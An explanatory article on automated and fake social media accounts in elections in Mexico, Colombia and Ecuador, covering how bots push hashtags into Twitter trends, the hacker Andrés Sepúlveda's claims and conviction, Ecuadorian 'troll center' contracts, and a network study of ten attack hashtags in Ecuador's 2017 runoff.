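# Social bots in the elections of Ecuador, Colombia and Mexico

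## Social bots and the votes in which they were reported

A social bot is a social media account that is run wholly or largely by software and passes as a person or a group of people. In an election, a party or its contractor can use such accounts to make a slogan look popular, attack an opponent or bury a discussion under repeated messages. Reports of social bots in Latin American politics go back to about 2010. In Ecuador, Colombia and Mexico, the best-known reports concern the Mexican elections of 2012 and 2018, the Colombian referendum of 2016 on a peace agreement, and the Ecuadorian presidential election of 2017.

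Most of the research is about Twitter (renamed X in July 2023), partly because Facebook gave outside researchers too little data to study bots there, as Gorwa and Guilbeault point out in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018). Virtually every study of bot activity therefore used Twitter, so the number of studies doesn't show how much of the manipulation took place on each platform.

### Bots, trolls and the accounts in between

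In a widely used definition, the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara and his colleagues describe a social bot as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". *Social Bots* (2017), which compares several definitions, calls this one good but slightly too narrow, since bots also operate elsewhere online. The word "interacts" is rather too strong for election campaigns. According to Gorwa and Guilbeault, most social bots of the period followed fixed scripts to post prepared messages or copy other users' posts, and could not hold a conversation.

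A botnet is a set of bots that one operator runs together. The word comes from computer security, where it means a network of machines that malware has taken over, and older texts still use it that way. A fake account is one with an invented or stolen identity, whether software or a person runs it. Trolls are people who post to provoke or harass, sometimes for pay. In Colombia, a *bodega* (literally "warehouse") is an organised group of accounts, often paid and mostly run by people, that pushes political messages. Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public support, using bots, hired people or both.

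Gorwa and Guilbeault report that Polish speakers often use "troll" and "bot" for any manipulation, automated or not, and that British and American journalists did much the same when they wrote about Russian interference in 2016. So when a candidate in Quito or Mexico City complains of bots, readers cannot tell from the complaint alone whether any software was involved.

Many accounts are what researchers call cyborgs. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) describes these as accounts that a person controls at some times and that operate as bots at others. One example in Venezuela presented itself as the branch of the opposition party Voluntad Popular in the small town of Bejuma. In *Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela*, Forelle, Howard and colleagues (2015) found that it reposted more than 100 of other politicians' messages through Botize, a service for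 automating accounts, but posted its own through TweetDeck, a dashboard for managing accounts. Party staff may well have written the account's own messages.

Some people volunteer their real accounts for automated campaigning, as supporters did in the British general election of 2017. Others lose control of their accounts without noticing. For *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) signed up a test account to a Turkish scheme that offered free followers and stole passwords. Over six months, the operators posted 563 messages through it and quickly deleted them. The real owner of such an account keeps using it and may never see the messages that others post through it.

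There are no agreed thresholds of automation separating human accounts from cyborgs, which combine human and automated activity, or cyborgs from bots. A person who schedules a week of posts in advance uses some automation, as does a newspaper that posts its headlines automatically. Any figure for the number of bots in an election therefore depends on the thresholds the researcher chooses.

### From an account to the trending list

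Operators of campaign bots can register new accounts under invented names, buy them from a supplier or take over those of real users. Early political bots were often easy to spot because they had no profile picture. *Bots políticos en Twitter en la campaña presidencial #Ecuador2017* (Puyosa, 2017) reports that by 2017 more and more of them had all the features of a personal account and kept to the daytime hours of ordinary users.

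The operator then connects the accounts to a program, usually through Twitter's application programming interface (API) or a commercial service such as Botize. The API lets software read and post without opening the website, and services like Botize do the same job for people who cannot write code. The program posts prepared messages or reposts whatever certain accounts publish. Reposting, liking and repeating a message to raise its visible popularity is called amplification.

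Political bots tend to work around a hashtag, a word or phrase marked with # that gathers all posts on a subject. If enough accounts post the hashtag at nearly the same moment, it can enter the trending topics, the platform's list of phrases rising quickly in use. People who follow none of the accounts can then see it. Some click on it, argue with it or repeat it, so part of the traffic becomes genuine. Twitter's rules forbade automatic posting with a hashtag, but Puyosa notes that the company acted on breaches when users reported them.

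The weak point is how Twitter computed its list of trending topics. When users accused the company in late 2010 of suppressing #wikileaks, it replied in a blog post, *trend or not trend*, that a topic enters the list when its volume rises sharply above its usual level. There were many posts about WikiLeaks, but there had been many the day before too. In November 2016, between the Colombian and Ecuadorian votes, Twitter still described the rule in similar terms, saying that the list favoured topics popular now over topics popular for a while or every day. X keeps that wording and adds that the number of posts is only one of the factors.

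Such a rule penalises slow growth. Gilad Lotan, an analyst at SocialFlow, studied the hashtags of the 2011 Occupy Wall Street protests, and Nieman Lab reported his main finding, that the movement's steady rise on Twitter had made it harder for it to trend. #OccupyBoston trended in numerous American cities but never in Boston. Someone with a botnet can exploit the same rule. Suppose one hashtag draws a steady 10,000 posts an hour, and another, coined this morning, goes from none to 300 in ten minutes. The new hashtag can trend ahead of the larger one because the larger one has not grown. A campaign's new attack slogan also starts from zero, and software can produce the sudden burst of posts more reliably than volunteers can.

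A hashtag can trend in a small country without a large burst of posts. The attack hashtags that Puyosa followed in Ecuador became trending topics after about 100 to just over 1,000 accounts posted them within 15 minutes. Those accounts included real activists and politicians, so these figures are not counts of bots.

The clearest measurement of faked trends comes from Turkey. Elmas and colleagues found groups of accounts that each posted a chosen phrase once, at about the same time, and deleted the post minutes later. Twitter refreshed its list of trends every five minutes without checking whether the posts behind a trend still existed, so the phrase stayed on the list after the posts were deleted. They counted more than 19,000 such phrases and at least 108,000 accounts, and attributed at least 47 percent of the top five daily trends in Turkey and at least 20 percent of the top ten trends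 worldwide to this method.

A place on Twitter's trending list makes a phrase visible, but whether other users take it up depends on the message. Well-known users picked up a slogan for a candidate in the 2019 rerun of the Istanbul mayoral election, and the wider public followed. Accounts had pushed an advertisement for a café in the same way, but no one else picked it up. By 2016, users also saw different lists, because Twitter by default tailored each list to the user's location and the accounts they followed.

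The press can also spread a hashtag to readers who have never used Twitter. Elmas and colleagues assume that journalists treat trends as a fair picture of what the public is discussing, but they did not test this. Barredo Ibáñez, Palomo and colleagues (2015), in *Una encuesta exploratoria para cuantificar la influencia de las redes sociales*, surveyed journalists at Ecuador's main media in 2014 and found that they interacted little with their audiences and made limited use of amateur material in the news. Reporting a trending topic is different from printing readers' contributions, and easier, so the survey does not rule out that journalists reported trends, but it suggests that trends did not automatically become news stories.

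### The four votes

Mexico elects its president in a single round. On 1 July 2012, Enrique Peña Nieto of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) won with 39.17 percent of the vote. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who led a left-wing coalition, took 32.41 percent, and Josefina Vázquez Mota of the governing National Action Party (PAN) took 26.03 percent. During the campaign, students had marched against what they saw as television's bias towards Peña Nieto, and critics used the nickname "Peñabots" for accounts supporting him that they believed were automated. López Obrador asked the electoral tribunal to annul the result, without success.

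López Obrador won the next election, on 1 July 2018, leading a new party, Morena. He took about 53 percent of the vote, against 22 percent for Ricardo Anaya, the candidate of a PAN-led coalition, and 16 percent for the PRI's candidate, José Antonio Meade.

On 2 October 2016, Colombians voted on the agreement that the government of Juan Manuel Santos had negotiated with the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla force. The government campaigned for Yes, and the Centro Democrático, the party of former president Álvaro Uribe, campaigned for No. No won by 50.2 percent to 49.8, with a turnout of only 37.43 percent, according to *Plebiscito de refrendación de los Acuerdos de Paz* (2017), a report by MOE, a Colombian network of civil-society election observers. The Constitutional Court spent more than seven months reviewing the law for the referendum and published its full judgment only on 12 August,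 seven weeks before the vote. By then both sides had been advertising for months, and the electoral authority had not restrained them because the campaign had not officially begun.

Ecuador's 2017 election was the first in a decade without Rafael Correa as a candidate. His party, Alianza País, nominated his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno. The main challenger was Guillermo Lasso, a conservative with his own movement, CREO. To win in the first round, a candidate needed more than 40 percent of the valid vote and a ten-point lead. Moreno led the first round on 19 February but fell short of 40 percent. *Tracking Elections* (Riofrio, Raza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.36 percent for Moreno and 28.09 percent for Lasso, with six other candidates behind them. Moreno won the runoff on 2 April by 51.16 percent to 48.84.

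The margins ranged from less than half a point in Colombia to about 31 points in Mexico in 2018. Almost any influence on voters could in principle have decided a result as close as Colombia's, so the closeness is not evidence for any particular influence.

### A small audience that mattered to politicians

Few voters in these countries used Twitter. For Ecuador, Puyosa gives 1.2 million users, about 10 percent of the voting population. Riofrio and colleagues give more than 2 million active users, a figure from a 2015 marketing conference, which would be about one voter in six by Puyosa's ratio. Puyosa's estimate fits the other evidence somewhat better, since only 36 percent of Ecuadorian households had internet access in 2016. Neither estimate counts only voters, because minors, companies and bots also have accounts. Correa's account had 2.88 million followers in January 2017, more than either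 estimate for the whole country. If the estimates are roughly right, many of those followers were abroad or fake.

Surveys elsewhere also found that only a minority of people used Twitter. Vanderbilt University's 2018/19 survey found that less than 8 percent of adults in Latin America and the Caribbean used it, while 64.4 percent used WhatsApp and 56.2 percent Facebook. For Mexico, Media Landscapes' *Social networks* cites a 2019 industry survey in which 25 percent of internet users were on Twitter. About 65 percent of Mexicans were online, so roughly one person in six used Twitter. In Colombia, MOE tracked the conversation about the referendum on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram from June to October 2016 and found 763,430 authors, in a country with almost 35 million eligible voters.

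Only some social network users read or shared political information there. In *Political Social Media Users in the Americas*, Brunelle (2013) reported that 9.3 percent of adults in Mexico, 12.4 percent in Colombia and 15.2 percent in Ecuador had done so in 2012.

Parties may have paid for hashtags partly out of misjudgment. Puyosa thinks that Ecuador's politicians and their advisers overrated Twitter's influence. But the tenth of the population that used it was unrepresentative. Forelle and colleagues describe Venezuela's users as few, urban, wealthy, young and engaged in politics, and such people argue about elections with others. Politicians used Twitter too. Latin American leaders were the most active in the world on social media, according to AS/COA's *Weekly Chart*, and Correa answered citizens' requests from his personal account. Ecuador's private and state media were openly at odds,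 and its journalists and humorists fought with government activists on Twitter daily. Reporters and rival campaign teams saw a trending hashtag within the hour. Consultants could also show clients a trending hashtag far more easily than a change in a voter's mind.

### Earlier reports from Venezuela and Ecuador

Puyosa dates the routine use of these tactics in Venezuela to 2010, so they were not new to the region in 2017. The methods she lists include paid groups that broke into political debates, bots of the state communication system that pushed hashtags into the trending topics, and automated attacks on users whose posts contained certain critical keywords. Also in 2010, Diosdado Cabello, a leading figure of the ruling party, complained that the opposition thought it owned social networking and promised to "assault social networks".

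The first measurements found less automation than the rhetoric suggested. Forelle and colleagues collected 205,077 reposts of messages by six Venezuelan politicians between January and May 2015 and checked which application had sent each one. About 2 percent came from services built for automation. The share was highest for an opposition leader, Leopoldo López, at 4.4 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for President Nicolás Maduro. The method would miss bots that posted through ordinary applications, and the sample covers five months without a national election. Even so, the results count against the assumption that only governments used such tools.

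Similar tactics appeared later in Argentina and Colombia. Puyosa dates their first use in Ecuador to 2012 and their routine use there from the 2013 presidential election onwards. The tactics did not always work. Before the 2017 race, supporters of Correa's government ran a campaign called #SomosMás ("we are more") against Crudo Ecuador, an amateur who made political memes and had a moderate following on Facebook. The campaign made him more popular and gave him a political standing he had not had before.

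## Testimony from hired operators and records of contracts

On 31 March 2016, Bloomberg Businessweek published "How to Hack an Election", a profile of Andrés Sepúlveda, a Colombian hacker serving ten years in prison. Sepúlveda said that for eight years he had spied on candidates and manipulated social media for political clients in Nicaragua, Panama, Honduras, El Salvador, Colombia, Mexico, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Venezuela. He did not name Ecuador. Jordan Robertson, who led the reporting, told the American broadcaster Public Radio International (PRI, 2016) that his team worked on the story for nine months, met Sepúlveda several times in Bogotá and sent him hundreds of written questions.

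### A price list and 30,000 bots

Sepúlveda described a business with set prices. *Political cyberhacker Andrés Sepúlveda reveals how he digitally rigged elections* (Staufenberg, 2016) reports that clients paid about $12,000 a month for a team to hack smartphones, clone web pages and send mass emails and texts, and that for $20,000 they also got interception and digital attacks. Robertson told the radio programme Texas Standard that orders came through campaign strategists and that most of the candidates knew nothing about them. Sepúlveda said he worked mostly for Juan José Rendón, a Venezuelan consultant in Miami who had advised presidential campaigns in several countries.

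Sepúlveda said his biggest job was Enrique Peña Nieto's 2012 campaign in Mexico, for which he had a budget of $600,000. At his list prices, that would have paid for his more expensive package for two and a half years. The budget also covered espionage, however, so it was not the price of a botnet alone. He said his team installed malware in the routers at Andrés Manuel López Obrador's headquarters and read speeches before the speechwriters had finished them.

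Engadget's *Hacker claims he helped swing Mexican election* (2016) mentions two sets of Twitter accounts: fake accounts with messages written by hand, and an "army" of 30,000 bots. VICE describes both sets together as 30,000 fake profiles. Only the automated accounts would count as social bots. The hacker, Sepúlveda, also said he had written a program called Social Media Predator to manage large numbers of fake accounts.

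The accounts were meant to steer discussion towards subjects that suited Peña Nieto, such as his plan to end drug violence, and to damage his rivals. Sepúlveda said he had found one of López Obrador's weak points in an internal staff memo and then pushed it until it trended. According to Splinter's *Jailed hacker claims he helped Mexican president win the 2012 election*, the message was that the peso would sink as López Obrador rose in the polls.

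### Emails, denials and a dismissed complaint

Sepúlveda said that he had destroyed the evidence after Peña Nieto's victory, but he had kept an "insurance file" of original emails. Morris (2016) reports in *Did Trump’s Campaign Try to Hire a Latin American Election Hacker?* that some were exchanges with Rendón, and that an expert who vetted them for Bloomberg thought they appeared genuine. Bloomberg's reporters also saw screenshots, files and computer code. An anonymous source in the Mexican campaign "substantially confirmed" Sepúlveda's account of his own role and Rendón's.

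Rendón denied the allegations. He told Adams, who interviewed him for the broadcaster Univision in *Political consultant, JJ Rendon denies involvement in Mexican hacking allegations*, that he barely knew Sepúlveda, though he had once hired him to work on the website of his Bogotá office, and Sepúlveda's wife had worked for him as an account manager. He told Bloomberg that the emails were fakes. He acknowledged working with PRI candidates for 16 years but, citing confidentiality, would not say whether Peña Nieto's campaign had been a client. The Mexican government denied "any relationship" with either man, and the PRI's leader, César Camacho, called the story absurd.

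If the emails are genuine, they are good evidence that the two men worked together, and Rendón's admissions make that easier to believe. They are much weaker evidence about Twitter. None of the outlets that retold the story names any of the 30,000 accounts, so outsiders cannot check them, and the number comes from Sepúlveda himself. The number is possible, since Elmas and colleagues later found more than three times as many accounts behind the faked trends in Turkey. Bloomberg wrote that some of his descriptions matched published reports of the campaigns and that it could not verify other details. The matches add little, since Sepúlveda could have read those reports.

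He also had reasons to exaggerate. He hoped that the public would see him as reformed and support a shorter sentence. He also said that he had software that could spot Islamic State recruiters on Twitter within minutes of their signing up, and he wanted to share it with the United States and other governments. A reputation for having made a president would help him promote it. His claims about results are the hardest to believe. He said that in one Mexican race his computers phoned tens of thousands of voters at three in the morning with calls that pretended to come from a rival campaign, and that the angry voters made that candidate lose a close contest. The calls may have happened, but the result doesn't show why people voted as they did. Bloomberg wrote that he had helped Peña Nieto "eke out a victory", but Splinter pointed out that the margin was more than three million votes.

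A representative of the PAN, the party of the third-placed candidate, complained to Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE) that Sepúlveda's alleged work might have broken the rules on campaign income and spending. INE (2016) ruled on the complaint on 4 May by a majority of eight votes. That September, teleSUR's *Electoral Institute Refuses to Probe Hacker's Claims of 2012 Election Fraud* (2016) reported that the institute's complaints commission had voted two to one to dismiss a PAN complaint as "frivolous" because it relied on a press story. Pamela San Martín, a member of the institute, asked why it had investigated other allegations from the press and not this one. INE's *Resolución del Consejo General del Instituto Nacional Electoral* (2016) deals with a further proceeding, this time against the PAN representative for filing a frivolous complaint. A dismissal on those grounds does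 not establish whether Sepúlveda was telling the truth.

### The Colombian conviction

Sepúlveda went to prison for what he did during Colombia's 2014 presidential election. President Juan Manuel Santos was running for re-election while his government negotiated with the FARC, and his strongest rival was Óscar Iván Zuluaga of the Centro Democrático. A criminal court in Bogotá, the Juzgado Octavo Penal del Circuito de Bogotá (2019), found that Zuluaga's campaign had hired Sepúlveda for computer security and to protect and manage its social media. The court also found that he had illegally obtained secret files from an intelligence agent and a police officer and had published some of the material on his own website.

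Investigators arrested Sepúlveda on 5 May 2014, about three weeks before the first round of Colombia's presidential election. On 10 April 2015 a judge sentenced him to 120 months in prison and a fine. Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Fue condenado a 10 años de prisión el hacker Andrés Sepúlveda* (2015) lists the five offences as conspiracy, unauthorised access to a computer system, violation of personal data, use of malicious software and espionage. He had admitted to the spying and accepted a reduced penalty in exchange for cooperating with prosecutors, according to Colombia Reports' *Opposition hacker gets 10 years for spying on Colombia peace process* (2015). None of the offences involves running bots or fake accounts. The conviction makes it more believable that he spied on campaigns elsewhere, but it doesn't support his figures for Twitter.

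The evidence is better that Zuluaga's campaign paid Sepúlveda for work that included social media. In a statement quoted by Colombia Reports, Zuluaga confirmed that his campaign had used Sepúlveda's office, though only for "outreach on social media and computer security programming". In July 2014, with Sepúlveda in custody, Zuluaga's son, who managed the campaign, reached a settlement with Sepúlveda's brother over unpaid fees. The campaign paid 230 million pesos, then a little over $120,000, and entered the sum in the electoral authority's public register of campaign accounts. It is rare for the buyer, seller and price all to be on record. But a fee for managing social media can cover running a candidate's official pages as well as running a botnet, so the payment alone doesn't show that the campaign bought bots.

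The affair became one of the main subjects of the election. Colombia Reports noted that Zuluaga still won the first round, then lost the second to Santos. If the affair cost him votes, it was most likely because voters learned of the espionage, so those lost votes do not show whether any bots had worked.

Prosecutors later used Sepúlveda's account at the trial of Luis Alfonso Hoyos, the coordinator of Zuluaga's campaign, whom they charged with directing and paying for the espionage. An investigator repeated what Sepúlveda had told him in interviews, and a police officer presented files that Sepúlveda had picked out from his email account. Sepúlveda attended but refused to speak. The judge acquitted Hoyos in March 2019, and the Tribunal Superior de Bogotá (2019) upheld the acquittal that August. The judge was unwilling to rely on second-hand statements and on files that their owner had selected.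 The acquittal doesn't show that Sepúlveda lied, because the prosecution had to prove Hoyos's part beyond reasonable doubt. Bloomberg's reporters, unlike the court, could question Sepúlveda directly, but they too depended on records that he had chosen to keep and show.

About a month before the arrest, Hoyos took him to the television channel RCN, saying he had important information. The channel's judicial editor listened to him but dropped the matter because the story seemed too flimsy.

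### The Peñabots before and after Sepúlveda

People were talking about Peñabots in 2012, four years before Sepúlveda's interview. Ricardo Monreal, who had coordinated López Obrador's campaign that year, told VICE that his side had publicly denounced "a network of foreign publicists and bot operators" at the time. If so, the accusation is independent of Sepúlveda's story. It also fits that story fairly well, since Sepúlveda was a foreigner and said he had recruited hackers from all over Latin America. However, a losing campaign might be expected to make such an accusation. Ernesto Cordero, who had worked for the PAN's candidate, Josefina Vázquez Mota, said he had never felt spied on, but he would not have noticed competent spying.

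After the campaign, the nickname came up again in late 2014, when automated accounts flooded #YaMeCanse ("I've had enough"), a hashtag used by people protesting over the disappearance of 43 students. By 2018 it was a common name for any bots that favoured the PRI, according to *#ElectionWatch* (2018), part of a series by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The group also reported a bot campaign for Juan Carlos Lastiri, the PRI's candidate for a Senate seat in Puebla. On 30 and 31 May 2018 his supporters produced 31,000 mentions of the hashtag #LastiriSi. One account can produce hundreds of mentions, so the number of bots was certainly much lower. The shared nickname does not mean that the same people ran the accounts in 2012, 2014 and 2018.

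Much larger totals circulate online. People often repeat a figure of 640,321 Peñabot accounts on Facebook, with no source and no explanation of who counted them or how. Facebook shared so little data that it is hard to see how an outsider could have arrived at such an exact number. The Lastiri case is far smaller, but the candidate, the hashtag and two dates are known, so other researchers can look for the posts.

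Sellers of such services have continued to advertise in Mexico. Another instalment of DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* is about Carlos Merlo of the firm Victory Lab, who quoted prices of up to a million pesos ($50,000) a month but refused to name the fake news sites he said he ran.

### Ecuador's "troll center" and the agencies around it

No operator in Ecuador has told his story as Sepúlveda did, and the evidence comes mainly from company registers, contracts and payments. On 24 March 2015 Fundación MilHojas, an Ecuadorian organisation of investigative journalists, published pictures of the office of a company called Ribeney in an expensive business district of Quito. The office was decorated with images of President Rafael Correa and Che Guevara. MilHojas said Ribeney's employees ran multiple social media accounts to monitor and attack the opposition, and described the company as one of the government's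 "troll centers".

PanAm Post (2015), a news site, reported the findings the next day with details of the company. Ribeney began operating in August 2013 with less than $1,000 in capital. Three months later it signed a 90-day contract worth more than $200,000 with the Ministry of Strategic Sectors to design a media campaign in support of oil exploration. Its general manager had previously worked as a farm labourer, among other jobs, according to social security records. Advertising oil drilling is a different service from attacking critics on Twitter, so these details bear on how the government awarded contracts, and may well make a reader suspect that Ribeney was a front.

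Ribeney shared an address and a shareholder with another company, Medaglia. Medaglia had first registered at the same address as two advertising agencies, Percrea and Ximah Digital. Percrea's manager was Carlos Alvarado, whose brothers Fernando and Vinicio were senior officials in Correa's government. MilHojas put Medaglia's government contracts at more than a million dollars. Seven dated from 2013 and 2014, including one for $270,000 for a vaguely titled "citizen strategy" and one for over $160,000 for a campaign against child labour. These links make it likely that the companies belonged to one circle with access to the government, but they do not establish what work the staff in the Quito office were doing. The government had not replied to the allegations when PanAm Post published its report.

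The most useful evidence on the accounts themselves came a few months earlier, from Juan Carlos Váscones, the chief executive of Ximah Digital. In September 2014 an anonymous YouTube video identified him as an administrator of the Facebook page of El Patriota, a well-known troll who defended Correa. Váscones admitted that his company had created the page but denied any part in the Twitter account of the same name. He was also the representative in Ecuador of IMS Corp, Twitter's commercial partner in Latin America. His admission ties an agency to a troll's page but does not suggest that software wrote the posts. Journalists, unlike the platform, could not see who logged in to the Twitter account. Facebook had that kind of access in 2020 when it tied a network of accounts aimed at Ecuador to a public relations firm called Estraterra.

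Primicias' *Agencias de ‘trolls’, relacionadas con pagos de Alianza PAIS* reports that Correa's party, Alianza País, paid $15,000 in 2014 to Javier Sarmiento, a shareholder in Ximah Digital. The Ecuadorian news site describes Ximah Digital as an agency that specialised in creating troll or anonymous accounts. Sarmiento's brother had worked closely with Vinicio Alvarado in the public administration secretariat. The payment links the party to the agency more directly than a shared address does, but money paid to a shareholder was not necessarily for trolls, and $15,000 would have bought little more than a month of Sepúlveda's cheaper package.

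The term "troll center" is a poor guide to an operation's size. Prosecutors investigating corruption in the courts of Guayas province found that a publicist, Mayra Salazar, spread messages on social media for whoever asked her to. Primicias' *Caso Purga* calls her operation a small "troll center". The case file lists two troll accounts on Twitter, which one person could run by hand and which Salazar used against people whom a politician, Pablo Muentes, had asked her to target.

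A purchase for the 2017 presidential campaign is easier to interpret because the product was amplification. In January 2018 The New York Times published an investigation of Devumi, a company that sold Twitter followers and retweets. According to Ecuador Times' *New York times* (2018), the newspaper found that an adviser to Lenín Moreno had acquired "tens of thousands of followers and retweets" for his campaign accounts. It is unclear whether any voter noticed, and the adviser may have acted without Moreno's knowledge. Correa already had so many followers that gaining tens of thousands would hardly have made Moreno stand out.

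## The networks behind ten attack hashtags in Ecuador's 2017 runoff

The Ecuadorian contracts and payments link agencies to the governing party but do not show which accounts pushed any particular hashtag. Puyosa, of the Universidad Central de Venezuela, mapped the accounts that posted ten attack hashtags during the runoff campaign between Lenín Moreno and Guillermo Lasso, and concluded that both camps had used botnets. She thought the government's side had used them better because its bots worked alongside real activists and officials.

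### Choosing and mapping the hashtags

Puyosa used data from Trendinalia, a website that keeps statistics on trending topics. For each day from 12 to 30 March 2017, she selected the highest-placed hashtag in Ecuador's top 100 that personally attacked a candidate for president or vice-president. On some days no new hashtag qualified, so she ended up with ten, all of which had reached the top ten.

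She collected the data with NodeXL, a Microsoft Excel template that downloads posts through Twitter's API and turns them into a network. Each account is a node, and a link joins two accounts when one has interacted with the other, such as by reposting or mentioning it. If 50 accounts repost a party leader's message, the leader's node has 50 links and is at the centre of a star-shaped cluster.

NodeXL then sorted the nodes into clusters, groups of accounts with many links among themselves and few to everyone else. Puyosa chose the Clauset-Newman-Moore algorithm, which suits networks of moderate size. It looks for the division into clusters that has the highest modularity, a measure explained by Clauset, Newman and Moore, in *Finding community structure in very large networks*. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside clusters, minus the share that would fall inside them if the same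 accounts, each with the same number of links, had connected at random:

Q = Σ (e − a²)

The sum runs over all clusters. For each one, e is the share of the network's links that lie inside it, and a is the share of all link ends that belong to its accounts. Without the subtraction, the best division would always be a single cluster of every account, since it would contain every link.

Suppose six accounts form two trios, with every account linked to the other two in its trio and one more link connecting the trios. Six of the seven links (0.86) lie inside a trio. Each trio has half of the link ends, so random connection would put 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 of the links inside a trio. The modularity is the difference between these two shares, about 0.36. With all six accounts in one cluster, it would be zero. According to Clauset and colleagues, a value above about 0.3 usually indicates significant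 community structure.

Comparing every possible division would take far too long, so the algorithm approximates the best one. It starts with each account in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union gives the highest modularity, until one cluster remains. The result is the division with the highest modularity found along the way. *Modularity and community structure in networks* presents another method that found divisions with higher modularity on every network in its comparison, so accounts on the border between two clusters might switch clusters under a different algorithm.

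A more serious limit for the study of bots is that the algorithm uses only the links between accounts, so it can't always distinguish a botnet from a circle of friends. Puyosa had to inspect the accounts in each cluster to decide what they were.

### Who the hashtags attacked

Seven of the ten hashtags attacked Lasso or his running mate, Andrés Páez, and two attacked Moreno. The tenth, #PrimoLeaks ("CousinLeaks"), fits the selection rule poorly because it took its name from Pedro Delgado, a cousin of President Rafael Correa. Delgado had opened an account on 9 March to publish documents linking senior officials to corruption. Puyosa counts the hashtag as an attack on the government's candidates.

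| Hashtag | Meaning | Target | Days in the top ten, March 2017 | Users posting within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #PáezDelincuente | Páez the criminal | Lasso's ticket | 24, 25 | about 100 |
| #LassoFalsso | a pun on *falso*, "false" | Lasso's ticket | 20, 21 | about 200 |
| #LassoPrivatizador | Lasso the privatiser | Lasso's ticket | 15, 16, 21, 22, 23 | over 200 |
| #LassoDeclaraTusBienesOffshore | Lasso, declare your offshore assets | Lasso's ticket | 28, 29 | over 500 |
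| #LassoEsMacri | Lasso is Macri | Lasso's ticket | 19, 20 | over 800 |
| #LassoEsOffshore | Lasso is offshore | Lasso's ticket | 16, 18 | over 800 |
| #LassoDevuelveLaPlata | Lasso, give back the money | Lasso's ticket | 17, 18 | not given |
| #PrimoLeaks | CousinLeaks | Moreno's side | 12, 18 | almost 200 |
| #LeninSeAhuevo | Lenín chickened out | Moreno's side | 25, 26 | over 1,000 |
| #LeninEsViolencia | Lenín is violence | Moreno's side | 29, 30 | over 1,000 |

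The last column counts everyone who posted, including people who objected to the hashtag. Lasso's supporters used #LassoPrivatizador, #PáezDelincuente and #LassoDevuelveLaPlata to answer the accusations, which added to the hashtags' volume. Puyosa thought these efforts failed and, in the case of #LassoDevuelveLaPlata, only helped to spread the attack.

### The 45 profiles in #LassoPrivatizador

#LassoPrivatizador spent five days in the top ten, more than any of the others, and its network had four clusters. In one, prominent politicians appeared together with accounts that Puyosa considered automated, among them the official account of Alianza País, the governing party. Another consisted of 45 fake profiles that resembled ordinary users but only reposted messages from government accounts. Mid-ranking public officials shared a cluster with more profiles of the same kind. The remaining cluster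 contained activists from Lasso's party, CREO. Some of them also seemed automated to her, because they reposted unusually often, never talked to other users and kept repeating the same links.

The 45 profiles are the study's best evidence of a botnet. They had dense, reciprocal links with one another but few with the other clusters. People who repost a minister are normally linked to the minister but not to each other, so dozens of apparent strangers with mutual links look like the work of one operator.

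Human activists can produce this pattern too. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, describe "follow trains", which political activists use to gain followers quickly, and note that researchers have labelled some accounts as bots for taking part in them. A ministry that asked its staff to repost official messages might also produce accounts that posted little else. Posting times would help distinguish bots from people, since 45 people are unlikely to repost the same messages within the same few seconds day after day. Puyosa does not report a comparison of posting times.

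Even if software ran the official party account, users could see whose it was, so it was not posing as an ordinary supporter. Counting it with the 45 profiles makes the automated share of the network look more deceptive than it was.

### Satirists, journalists and bots in #LeninSeAhuevo

#LeninSeAhuevo had an obvious cause. Moreno had refused to attend debates proposed by the Guayaquil Chamber of Commerce and by CNN, and had accepted only one invitation, from a teachers' network that supported the government. On Saturday 25 March the teachers called off the debate, according to Ecuador Times' *Lasso says Moreno flees his own debate* (2017). The hashtag entered the top ten that day.

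Puyosa judged that more real and influential people took part in this network than in any of the other nine. One cluster contained politicians, news media and critics of Correa such as the journalist Fernando Villavicencio, as well as some automated profiles. Crudo Ecuador, a meme-maker who had become famous because government supporters attacked him, also took part, and Puyosa centred her diagram of the network on his account. The second cluster consisted almost entirely of fake automated profiles, and the third contained similar profiles alongside real Lasso supporters from Guayaquil.

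Puyosa calls #LeninSeAhuevo the most successful hashtag against Moreno and attributes its success to the real participants. That seems right but incomplete, because the news may have mattered more than how the network was built. The cancelled debate gave many people a reason to make the same joke on the same weekend, so the hashtag might well have trended without any bots.

### Connected and detached botnets

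Puyosa's main conclusion is that local activists and mid-ranking officials on the government's side had many links with the botnets, while the opposition's bots were largely cut off from its activists. Most of the opposition's bots had existed before the campaign for some other purpose.

#PáezDelincuente is one of her clearer examples. It trended after only about 100 users had posted it. Local activists and leaders of Alianza País formed one cluster, while senior party figures and fake profiles formed another, and the government's activists had dense links across the network. CREO's supporters and bots also used the hashtag, to defend Páez, but had little connection with each other. In #LassoFalsso, a whole cluster consisted mainly of campaigners who identified themselves with the hashtag #SoyGuerreroDigital ("I am a digital warrior"). Four automated accounts with names that suggested groups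 of activists were central to spreading the attack.

Such connections can help a campaign reach voters whom extra bots cannot. A bot linked only to other bots adds to a hashtag's volume, but hardly any voters see its posts. When an activist reposts the same message, it goes to people who chose to follow the activist.

Puyosa found the opposite arrangement in #LeninEsViolencia, whose network was split into four medium-sized clusters, two small ones and about a dozen isolated accounts, pairs and trios. On 28 March police had to escort Lasso and his family from a football match between Ecuador and Colombia. ALnavío's *Los candidatos a la presidencia de Ecuador solo debaten en Twitter* (2017) quotes the posts that followed, in which Moreno condemned the violence and Lasso replied that it was the result of Moreno's "dirty campaign".

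Many of the accounts she labelled as automated frequently attacked *chavismo*, the movement founded by Venezuela's former president Hugo Chávez, and some mentioned Ecuador only occasionally. Others also reposted football news and curiosities. The account most central to spreading the hashtag dated from an earlier dispute over Ecuadorian pensions. These details suggest that nobody built the network for this election. But they are also consistent with the accounts belonging to real people, who might be expected to take an interest in football, Venezuela and pensions.

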